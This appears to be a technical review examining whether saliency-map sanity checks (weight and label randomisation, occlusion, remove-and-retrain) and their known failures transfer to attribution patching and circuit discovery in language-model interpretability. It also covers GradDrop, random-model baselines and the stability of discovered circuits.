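*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes that these results disqualify Guided Backpropagation, arguing that the tests used unsuitable tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct explanation would highlight the digit, but a random network's map might do so too, so the two maps could be similar even if the method depended on the weights. Many ImageNet pictures also show a single centred object.

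They therefore changed the task so that the correct map should differ from the random network's, and compared the plain gradient with Guided Backpropagation:

- In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of an MNIST digit was missing.
- In another, some of the digits came with an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
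- In a third, each image consisted of two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Both methods passed. On the paired photographs, maps from the trained network highlighted only the relevant half, while maps from untrained networks highlighted both halves.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these differences from example maps, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. They do not refute Sixt and colleagues' argument about the later layers, because the trained and random networks differed in every layer and the early layers alone could have changed the maps. To show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the later layers, Yona and Greenfeld would have had to randomise only those layers.

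### Noise gets the best score

The similarity measures can also favour noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, point out that SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for unrelated noise. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score in the weight test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so this may explain part of the plain gradient's good score.

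Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. While the lower layers are intact, a feature they do not respond to cannot affect the output, so a perfect explanation should keep giving it a score of zero. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Their theorem shows that if one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching the stronger group's positive contribution under random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

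These arguments matter most early in the cascade. Unlike them, the theorem of Nie and colleagues can explain why Guided Backpropagation gave the same map at the end, when every layer was random.

Binder and colleagues replaced the weight test with an occlusion test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, one after another, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, reversing the weight test's ranking. However, a good occlusion result doesn't show that a map depends on the weights. If most ImageNet classifiers rely on the outline of the main object, a map of that outline would do well for all of them. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change with the model's parameters, but recommend the weight test only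 as a yes-or-no check, not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their Smooth version randomises from the bottom layer upwards and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing. The gradient methods then scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

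Their Efficient version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the pixel scores of a map e into bins and computes the entropy ξ(e) of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. If ê is the map after randomising the whole network, the result is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

A larger increase counts as better, on the assumption that a random network's map should contain less information. On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no check, although they score poorly in absolute terms.

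This is a lenient criterion. A histogram ignores where the pixels are, so the entropy could stay the same if the highlighted area moved from a dog to the wall behind it. The entropy could also rise without any change in the order of the pixels. Purely random maps did not always come last in the ranking.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test responds to small and large disturbances. One of the revised versions beat the original in all 16 settings, though often narrowly. No version scored above 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

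### What a failure or a pass licenses

If a method gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network, that map cannot help anyone find a bug in the trained network or discover what that network learned. The map may still be useful for showing the image's edges or what the architecture does before training.

How far this conclusion extends beyond the tested case depends on why the method failed. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that a failure on one combination of network and task does not prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general. The mathematical analysis by Sixt and colleagues gives a more general reason to distrust the backward rules they studied. The proof for Guided Backpropagation covers random networks, and there are counterexamples among trained ones, so the method would need a new test on each kind of task.

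A pass establishes much less than a failure. It shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels, not that the highlighted pixels influenced the prediction or that their scores have the right size or sign. A program that mistakenly returned the gradient for the wrong class would pass both tests.

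## Would attribution patching pass the same randomisation tests?

No published study appears to have run either test directly, by comparing attribution patching scores for a trained language model with those for a randomised copy. The formula suggests that signed scores would pass, but that a ranking by absolute value could look much the same for both models. The closest experiment, on a two-layer transformer, gives the method some indirect support.

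### What the formula predicts

The weights in earlier layers determine δ in the score ∇M(a)·δ, and those in later layers shape the gradient. Guided Backpropagation and most variants of LRP lose information about the weights because their backward rules remove negative numbers or never produce them. Attribution patching uses the ordinary gradient, which keeps both signs, so the proofs that those methods lose information don't apply to it.

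The proofs do matter for variants that alter the backward pass, such as RelP, which replaces gradients with LRP coefficients, and GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not cover rules that keep negative entries, such as treating the LayerNorm factor as a constant, but each new rule would need its own test.

Exact patching should pass as well. Its counterpart is scoring features by removing them, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods of this kind reliably passed the cascading weight test on three image networks and a small network for wine-quality data. An accurate estimate of patching effects should therefore change with the weights too, but a poor estimate may not.

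### Similarity that comes from the prompts

When layers are randomised in a cascade from the output downwards, a component's δ stays the same until the randomisation reaches its own layer. Until then, only the gradient becomes random. As the calculation with random gradients showed, components with a large δ still tend to have large absolute scores. The signs of the scores become arbitrary, so the signed rankings should stop agreeing with the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues found this gap between absolute and signed similarity for gradient times input.

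Shared tokens could make the gap much wider. In Nanda's indirect-object example, every component has δ = 0 at the nine of the 14 tokens that both prompts share, even in a random model. Suppose a researcher scores the same components at all 14 positions, and the nonzero scores from the trained and random models are completely unrelated. In a ranking by absolute value, the nine shared positions tie for last place in both models. If p is the share of components that tie at zero, the rank correlation for a large number of components is

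3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

With p = 9/14, this is 0.94. If the nonzero signed scores are positive and negative equally often, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and the correlation is about 0. Excluding the shared tokens from the comparison removes this artificial similarity.

For the remaining components, the natural null is a ranking by ‖δ‖, which uses no gradient. To find out whether the trained and random models agree by more than this null explains, one can correlate the logarithms of their absolute scores and adjust for ln‖δ‖:

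(r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' log scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ln‖δ‖. If r is 0.49 and r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, the result is zero, so the size of δ accounts for all the similarity between the rankings. If r is 0.7 instead, the result is 0.41, so something else must also contribute to the similarity. This version suits components below the randomised layers, where both models have the same δ.

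### Which weights to randomise

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar controls and suggests running each method on networks that cannot contain the mechanism it is supposed to find. Several kinds of network meet this condition, and testing on them rules out different explanations.

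| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a similar ranking would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and prompts | Training has little influence on the ranking |
| All weights except the embeddings | Similarities between tokens | The embeddings may be enough to produce it |
| Only layers after the scored components | Their activations and δ | The learned gradient adds little |
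| One block | All other blocks | The ranking hardly depends on that block |
| Nothing, but the model is an early checkpoint without the behaviour | Whatever the model has learned so far | The ranking is not specific to the behaviour |

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so randomising the weights from the top layer down would also randomise the embeddings and change every activation. One would first have to give the embeddings their own copy of the matrix.

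The size of the random weights matters too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On their measures, models with these weights resembled the trained model more than the model with its starting weights did. If we compare a trained model with its starting weights, we could therefore mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the model has learned.

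A random model has not learned to prefer " Mary" on one prompt and " John" on the other, but its logit difference will still change a little between them. Although this difference is meaningless, patching a component has an exact effect on it, which attribution patching should still estimate. However, it no longer makes sense to express effects as a percentage of the gap between the prompts. If the gap is 0.01 and a head's effect is 0.05, the head appears to restore 500% of a behaviour that the model does not have. Researchers should compare unscaled effects as well as rankings, because rankings do not show whether all the effects are tiny.

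For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing the correlation between scores and actual intervention effects. This would be a poor way to detect learning with attribution patching, because an accurate estimator should do well on random models too. A better statistic T would measure how well the highest-scoring components reproduce the behaviour when everything else is patched out. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on B random models and computes

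p = (1 + number of random models with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

With 20 random models, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Shuffling the answers

The label test is harder to apply to language models. A language model's label is the next token, and if the labels of a whole training corpus were shuffled, there would be little to learn except how common each token is. A feasible version would train a small model from scratch on indirect-object sentences, with a randomly chosen name as the right answer to each. Once the model had memorised them, its logit differences would be large, so the metric would still be usable. But the repeated name would no longer determine the answer, so heads that detect the repetition should no longer be especially important. About half of the prompt pairs would have opposite answers and could be used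 for patching.

Another control takes less compute because it requires no training. The researcher keeps the model and randomly swaps which of the two names the metric counts as correct. If the metric is a logit difference, each swap reverses the sign of the metric and of every score on that prompt. Over many prompts, the average signed score approaches zero, but the average absolute score does not change.

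This matters for at least one published version of the method. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt a pruning method called Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) to corrupted prompts. It scores a component C as

I = average over prompts of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and F the metric. They note that this is attribution patching up to the absolute value. Suppose one head scores 1, 1, 1, 1 on four prompts and another scores 1, −1, 1, −1. HISP gives both a score of 1, although only one of them consistently supports the right name. Taking the absolute value after averaging would give 1 and 0.

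### A network with permuted weights

Conmy and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a weight test. They worried that a search for circuits might find one even in a network that never learned the behaviour, so they shuffled the head dimension of the query, key and value matrices in an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. This destroys what the heads compute but keeps properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer.

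The task was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The researchers used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and tried three methods on both networks:

- HISP
- Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep
- ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect

They then measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output and that of the full trained network. A low divergence for a circuit in the shuffled network would be a warning, because that network cannot do induction.

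All the methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the shuffled one, so they all used something the trained network had learned. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing could also fit the shuffled network when the replacement activations were zeros, and Subnetwork Probing could do so to some extent when they came from a corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues do not list HISP with corrupted activations, the version that matches attribution patching, among the methods with this problem.

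With zeros, HISP reduces to the absolute value of gradient times activation, so we would expect this result if the second prompt protects against an old fault of gradient times input. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one task on a very small model and compares circuits rather than lists of scores. Switching from zeros to corrupted activations also changed what replaced the discarded components, so the improvement may not come from a better ranking.

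The experiment may also be a poor guide to attribution patching with a logit difference, because it uses KL divergence as its metric. If the gradient comes from the clean run, as the formula indicates, KL divergence has zero gradient on the trained network but not on the shuffled one.

### Random baselines for features and probes

Heap and colleagues used random language models to study a related method, sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers often use attribution patching to score these features, so a flaw in the features would also affect the circuits built from them.

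The experiment used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, trained or random, another language model described what 100 features per autoencoder responded to, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature. The results for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random models did noticeably worse at the smallest sizes. Results were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

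However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough information about its input to contain one. Even if attribution patching estimated every effect in a circuit correctly, the neat labels on its features could therefore reflect the text rather than what the model learned.

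*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. Its experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, and the comparison with random copies measures only what training added.

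### Circuits that look right

A list of attention heads can persuade people in the same way as an edge-like saliency map, by matching what they expect. Researchers know the indirect-object circuit well, so a new method seems to work if it finds the name mover heads. But name movers copy different names on the two prompts, so their outputs probably have a large δ, and a ranking by ‖δ‖ alone might find them too.

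Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the connections in published circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The two versions of HISP scored almost the same when the metric was KL divergence.

| Task | HISP with corrupted activations | HISP with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
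| Docstring (predicting the next variable name) | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Such close agreement between two different formulas is odd and worth checking. If it holds, matching the expected circuits could not distinguish a version that also fitted the shuffled network from one that apparently did not. This is only suggestive, because the tasks were different. Conmy and colleagues also caution that the published circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

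A broader criticism of saliency research is that researchers often judged a method successful by looking at its maps, or by using a score that didn't measure anything users needed. Even an accurate map describes only the inputs someone has already examined, and they might learn as much by trying a few more examples. Passing a randomisation test doesn't show that a method helps people find faults in a network. A stricter test would plant a known fault, such as a trigger that changes the predicted class, and check whether the method helps people find it.

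Researchers who study circuits have a good reply, which is that a proposed circuit can be tested. If its components carry out a task, the model should still do the task when researchers patch out everything else, and should stop doing it when they patch out only those components. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these predictions into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. None of the six circuits they tested came from attribution patching. Programmers had built two of them into small transformers, and researchers had found the other four by hand in trained ones.

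The built-in circuits passed the three strictest tests:

- the circuit performs as well as the full model
- without the circuit, what remains of the model carries no information about the full model's performance
- the circuit has no unnecessary connections

None of the discovered circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit failed only the test of equal performance, and the docstring circuit passed only the test for unnecessary connections. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much loss.

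The discovered circuits were nevertheless far better than chance. Shi and colleagues compared each with 100 circuits made of random paths through the same model. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Unlike a comparison with a random network, this test keeps the trained weights and randomises the choice of connections. A method that uses activation differences can easily beat random circuits, so a circuit chosen by ‖δ‖ would be a more demanding comparison for attribution patching.

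Circuits from attribution patching sometimes fail such tests. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, first tried faster approximations, including edge attribution patching. It switched to activation patching because the resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour reasonably well, which could be checked without judging whether the circuits looked plausible.

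Passing is less conclusive, because several circuits can pass at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether a network's behaviour determines a unique explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. A minimal example is an OR circuit whose two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1. Either unit reproduces the output perfectly when the other is set to zero. Preferring the smaller circuit does not help choose between them, since they are the same size. Setting A to zero in the full network when the input is 1 shows that a circuit containing only A is incomplete, because that circuit predicts 0 while B keeps the network's output at 1.

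## Are the scores as noisy and unstable as image gradients?

A score can depend on what a model has learned and still change a lot from one input to the next. Saliency maps often look grainy and can differ sharply between two images that people cannot tell apart. Attribution patching avoids some of this noise, but the circuits researchers build from its scores can change substantially with the prompts and settings.

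### Why image gradients look like noise

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, but the gradient looks noisy when it changes so quickly between inputs that its value at one input poorly predicts its value at nearby ones.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) studied this in untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input. With one hidden layer of 200 units, the gradient changed smoothly as the input increased. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The gradient of a 50-layer network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, fell between the two.

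A rough calculation explains the difference. For two unrelated inputs, about half of the ReLUs that are active on the first are also active on the second, so each layer without a residual connection halves the correlation between the two gradients. A residual connection also carries the gradient past the layer unchanged. Adding the two paths doubles the variance of the gradient at each layer and multiplies the covariance by 1.5, so the correlation falls by only a quarter. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside each layer, slows the decline further because each new layer contributes a smaller share of the total.

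| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers | With L = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1/2)ᴸ | 0.00000006 |
| Residual | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.001 |
| Residual with batch normalisation | about 1/√L | 0.20 |

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses n noisy copies of the image to reduce this graininess:

SmoothGrad = average of ∇S(x + noise) over n copies

The SmoothGrad paper recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little benefit beyond 50 copies. If the gradients of the copies varied independently, averaging 50 of them would reduce the random variation by a factor of about 7. The evidence that averaging improved the maps was mostly visual. SmoothGrad also measures something slightly different from the original gradient, because its expected value is the gradient of a blurred version of S.

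In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, also from 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou tested the stability of saliency maps by looking for small changes to an image that altered the map but not the predicted class. On ImageNet, they changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even when they chose the direction of each change at random, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Two unrelated maps would share about 2% of these pixels, so the maps kept some of their structure. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it more.

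To first order, moving the input by d changes the gradient by Hd, where H is a curvature matrix. The leading error of attribution patching, ½δᵀHδ, contains the same kind of matrix. A gradient that changes quickly between the two prompts will therefore tend to give a bad estimate of the patch's effect.

### What carries over to a transformer

Transformers have residual connections and normalise the input to each block, so the last row of the table is probably the closest comparison. GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. A saliency map uses the gradient at the input, after it has passed back through every block, while attribution patching uses the gradient at the component being scored, after it has passed back through only the later blocks. Scores in late layers should therefore be less noisy than scores in early ones. This is an extrapolation from untrained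 ReLU networks without attention.

Attribution patching also sums products over a whole component, whereas a saliency map shows each pixel separately. Suppose each of the 64 entries in a head's value vector contributes the same small amount to the score, plus independent noise. The sum has 64 times the signal but only 8 times the noise. The benefit is smaller if the noise is correlated across entries or the true contributions have opposite signs.

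Researchers usually also average scores over many prompt pairs, which resembles SmoothGrad with real prompts in place of noisy copies. *Beyond Patching* provides some evidence on how much gradients vary with wording. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, averages gradients over five paraphrases of each of 100 examples. For twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small, the paper divided the average distance between the gradients of two paraphrases of the same example by the average distance between the mean gradients of two examples. The ratio was 0.13 on one version of subject–verb agreement, 0.57 on the indirect-object task and 0.81 on a task about coloured objects, so rewording a prompt can change the gradient almost as much as switching to another example. However, these gradients are taken with respect to the weights and are not multiplied by an activation difference, so they do not measure the noise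 in attribution patching scores.

Spectral Circuit Analysis then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the averaged gradients vary within each layer. It scores heads and MLP matrices by their share of these directions and by how well the gradients in that layer agree. This is meant to find a circuit that depends on the task rather than the wording. On the indirect-object task, its ranking of heads matched the known circuit less well than those from edge attribution patching and its variants, with an average precision of 0.69 against 0.86 to 0.89. Using more paraphrases did not help; average precision was 0.68 with two and 0.65 with fifteen. The main experiments test how well the rankings recover each behaviour, so they give only indirect evidence that the rankings are more stable than those from attribution patching.

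### Averaging signed or absolute scores

Averaging over prompts removes noise only if the scores keep their signs. Suppose a component has no effect and its scores are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. Over 100 prompts, the signed average is typically about 0.08σ in size, while the average of the absolute scores stays at about 0.80σ however many prompts there are.

If another component has equally noisy scores but a consistent effect of 0.3σ, its signed average is about 0.3σ, well above the noise. Its average absolute score is about 0.83σ, which is hard to distinguish from 0.80σ.

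Signed averages have the opposite weakness, because a component's positive and negative scores can cancel. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging. But they define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average exact effect, so a component whose real effects cancel across prompts can score high even though its contribution, by this definition, is zero.

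To measure how often this happens, they use a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of the absolute effects)

Effects of 2, 2, 2 and −2 give a ratio of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation on the indirect-object task, but did not test how much the order of averaging changes the accuracy of the ranking. Both averages come from the same scores, so a researcher can report both with almost no extra computation.

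### How much the scores vary between prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of patching every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts from the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Edge attribution patching estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

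Some of this variation is therefore real, and a perfect estimator would reproduce it. Méloux and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the gradient estimates. But the estimates were generally smaller than the exact effects and had smaller standard deviations. Only the ratio of standard deviation to mean was higher. Saturation could produce this pattern without any randomness. If a connection has an exact effect of 1 on every prompt, but the gradient is flat on half of them, half the estimates are 0 and half are 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the ratio is 1, although the true ratio is 0.

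An average over many prompts can be useful even when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is small enough to separate strong connections from weak ones, but ranking connections with similar scores is harder. With independent errors, two connections with true averages of 1.0 and 0.9 would be ranked in the wrong order 23% of the time, or 7% if the standard deviations were half as large. A circuit either includes or excludes each connection, so small errors in scores near the cutoff can change which connections it contains.

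### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the search for circuits on changed data, using a variant of edge attribution patching based on integrated gradients. In one test, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with replacement. In another, they generated new datasets, and in a third, they paraphrased the prompts. They measured the similarity of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of six connections that share five have a similarity of 5/7, or 0.71.

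| Task | Model | Resampled data | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
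| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The paper reports average overlaps of 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80 for the three tests, but the 0.80 excludes subject–verb agreement. Across the five rows that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because an average over resampled prompts should vary about as much as an average over the same number of new ones. On the indirect-object task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% with new data. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the tests probably differed in something else, such as the number or kind of prompts. The low overlaps in the first column may therefore overstate the effect of sampling.

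Some circuits were unstable even though they usually reproduced the model's answers. On the greater-than task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on only 21% of resampled prompts, but their average overlaps were just 0.33 and 0.42. This is more worrying than instability among circuits that rarely reproduce the model's answers.

The choice of settings mattered at least as much. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the estimator, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement activations. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, but their overlap with a median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. The 0.09 is for circuits of 10 and 28 connections, whose overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.07, between circuits of six and nine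 connections that shared only one.

Some connections recur. When the researchers varied several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in at least one of the 330 resulting circuits. The most common connection appeared in 92% of them, and three others appeared in more than 80%. Random circuits of this size would share almost nothing, so the method narrows the search greatly. But most of the connections it selects depend on the settings, and a diagram of a single circuit does not show which ones.

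Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Only one of the eight rows above meets this standard. They also propose describing a distribution over possible circuits, which could be as simple as reporting how often each connection appears. Neither measure shows that a circuit is right, because a biased estimator can select the same wrong connections every time.

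Text consists of discrete tokens, so it has no exact counterpart to an imperceptible change in pixels. The paraphrase test comes closest, and in that test the circuits were much more stable than the saliency maps of Ghorbani and colleagues. The comparison is loose, though, because each circuit came from a whole dataset and each saliency map from one image.

### Cancellation within one prompt

Scores can also be unstable on a single pair of prompts when a component affects the output through several routes that nearly cancel. Its direct effect travels along the residual stream to the logits, and its indirect effect passes through later heads and MLPs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If attribution patching overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −9.9 and the total falls to 0.1. A 10% understatement raises the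 total to 1.9.

An error of 10% in one route has become an error of 90% in the total. In general, cancellation multiplies the relative error of the indirect effect by

|indirect effect| / |total effect|

which is 9 in this example. A small curvature in later layers can therefore move an important component far down the ranking, even if the slope is a good approximation along every route. Unlike saturation, this does not require a flat gradient anywhere. A contrasting prompt offers no general protection, since both effects can depend on exactly the detail that differs between the prompts.

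### GradDrop

GradDrop, the remedy in AtP\*, interrupts the routes one layer at a time. For a model with L layers, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. The gradient can still bypass the layer through the residual stream.
2. Multiply the resulting gradient at each component by the component's δ, as usual.
3. Repeat for every layer, which gives each component L estimates.
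4. Add up their absolute values and divide by L − 1.

As a formula:

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ over layers ℓ of |∇M_ℓ · δ|

where ∇M_ℓ is the gradient with layer ℓ dropped. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping a component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

A component in layer 3 of a 12-layer model might have a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect that attribution patching estimates as −9.9, giving an ordinary score of 0.1. If the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8, dropping layer 8 leaves the direct effect of 10. Dropping layer 3 gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the total at 0.1. The GradDrop score is therefore (0 + 10 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1.0, ten times the ordinary score.

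The GradDrop score equals the true total only by coincidence. With a perfect estimate of the indirect effect, it would have been (10 + 10 × 1)/11, or about 1.8. The method is designed to allow some overestimates to avoid missing components. GradDrop would not help if the two opposing routes passed through different heads in the same layer, because dropping that layer would remove both.

GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, but it adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop without this reuse takes about as much compute as 72 forward passes, compared with about four for ordinary attribution patching.

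Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompt about Barcelona's country. It greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The three neurons they highlight had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect.

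The first two ratios fit the explanation well. They imply that errors in the indirect effect grew by factors of at least 4.35 and 11.2. The third neuron had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled. Two indirect effects through different layers may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop could also detect, but the ratio is not evidence that they did.

GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many prompt pairs, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. In the example, errors of 10% in either direction give estimates of 0.1 and 1.9, which average to the correct total of 1. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop mainly for single prompt pairs, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons scored over many pairs. They also leave GradDrop out of their proposed method for scoring connections, where opposing routes out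 of a component can get separate scores.

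## How closely do the scores match the interventions they estimate?

A stable score can still be wrong. Vision researchers had no direct way to tell whether a saliency map was correct, because nobody knows which pixels a trained classifier relied on. Attribution patching scores, however, can be compared with the exact effects of the interventions they estimate.

### Substitutes for a true map

A common test of saliency maps, the pointing game, measures how much a map overlaps with the object that people expect to matter. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that recognises baseball bats by the hitter and the glove. A correct map would highlight the hitter and the glove instead of the bat, so it would fail the test. The test is therefore least reliable when a model relies on a shortcut, which is often what people make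 saliency maps to find.

Deletion tests do without human expectations. They remove the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the prediction falls. But an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network after the removal, a test known as ROAR (remove and retrain):

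1. Rank the pixels of every image by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked fraction, say 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. A large drop means that the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image did not.

Some well-known methods did badly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected by integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation from the small photographs in CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients was poor at highlighting the pixels that contributed most, although it satisfies axioms such as completeness. GradCAM did well in both papers.

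Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the test then measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose an image contains two equally good cues and the original network uses only one. If the map correctly identifies that cue and it is removed, the retrained network learns the other and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

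The test also seems to favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind, and in the 2021 experiment, smoothing one method's maps brought its result close to GradCAM's. A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid block.

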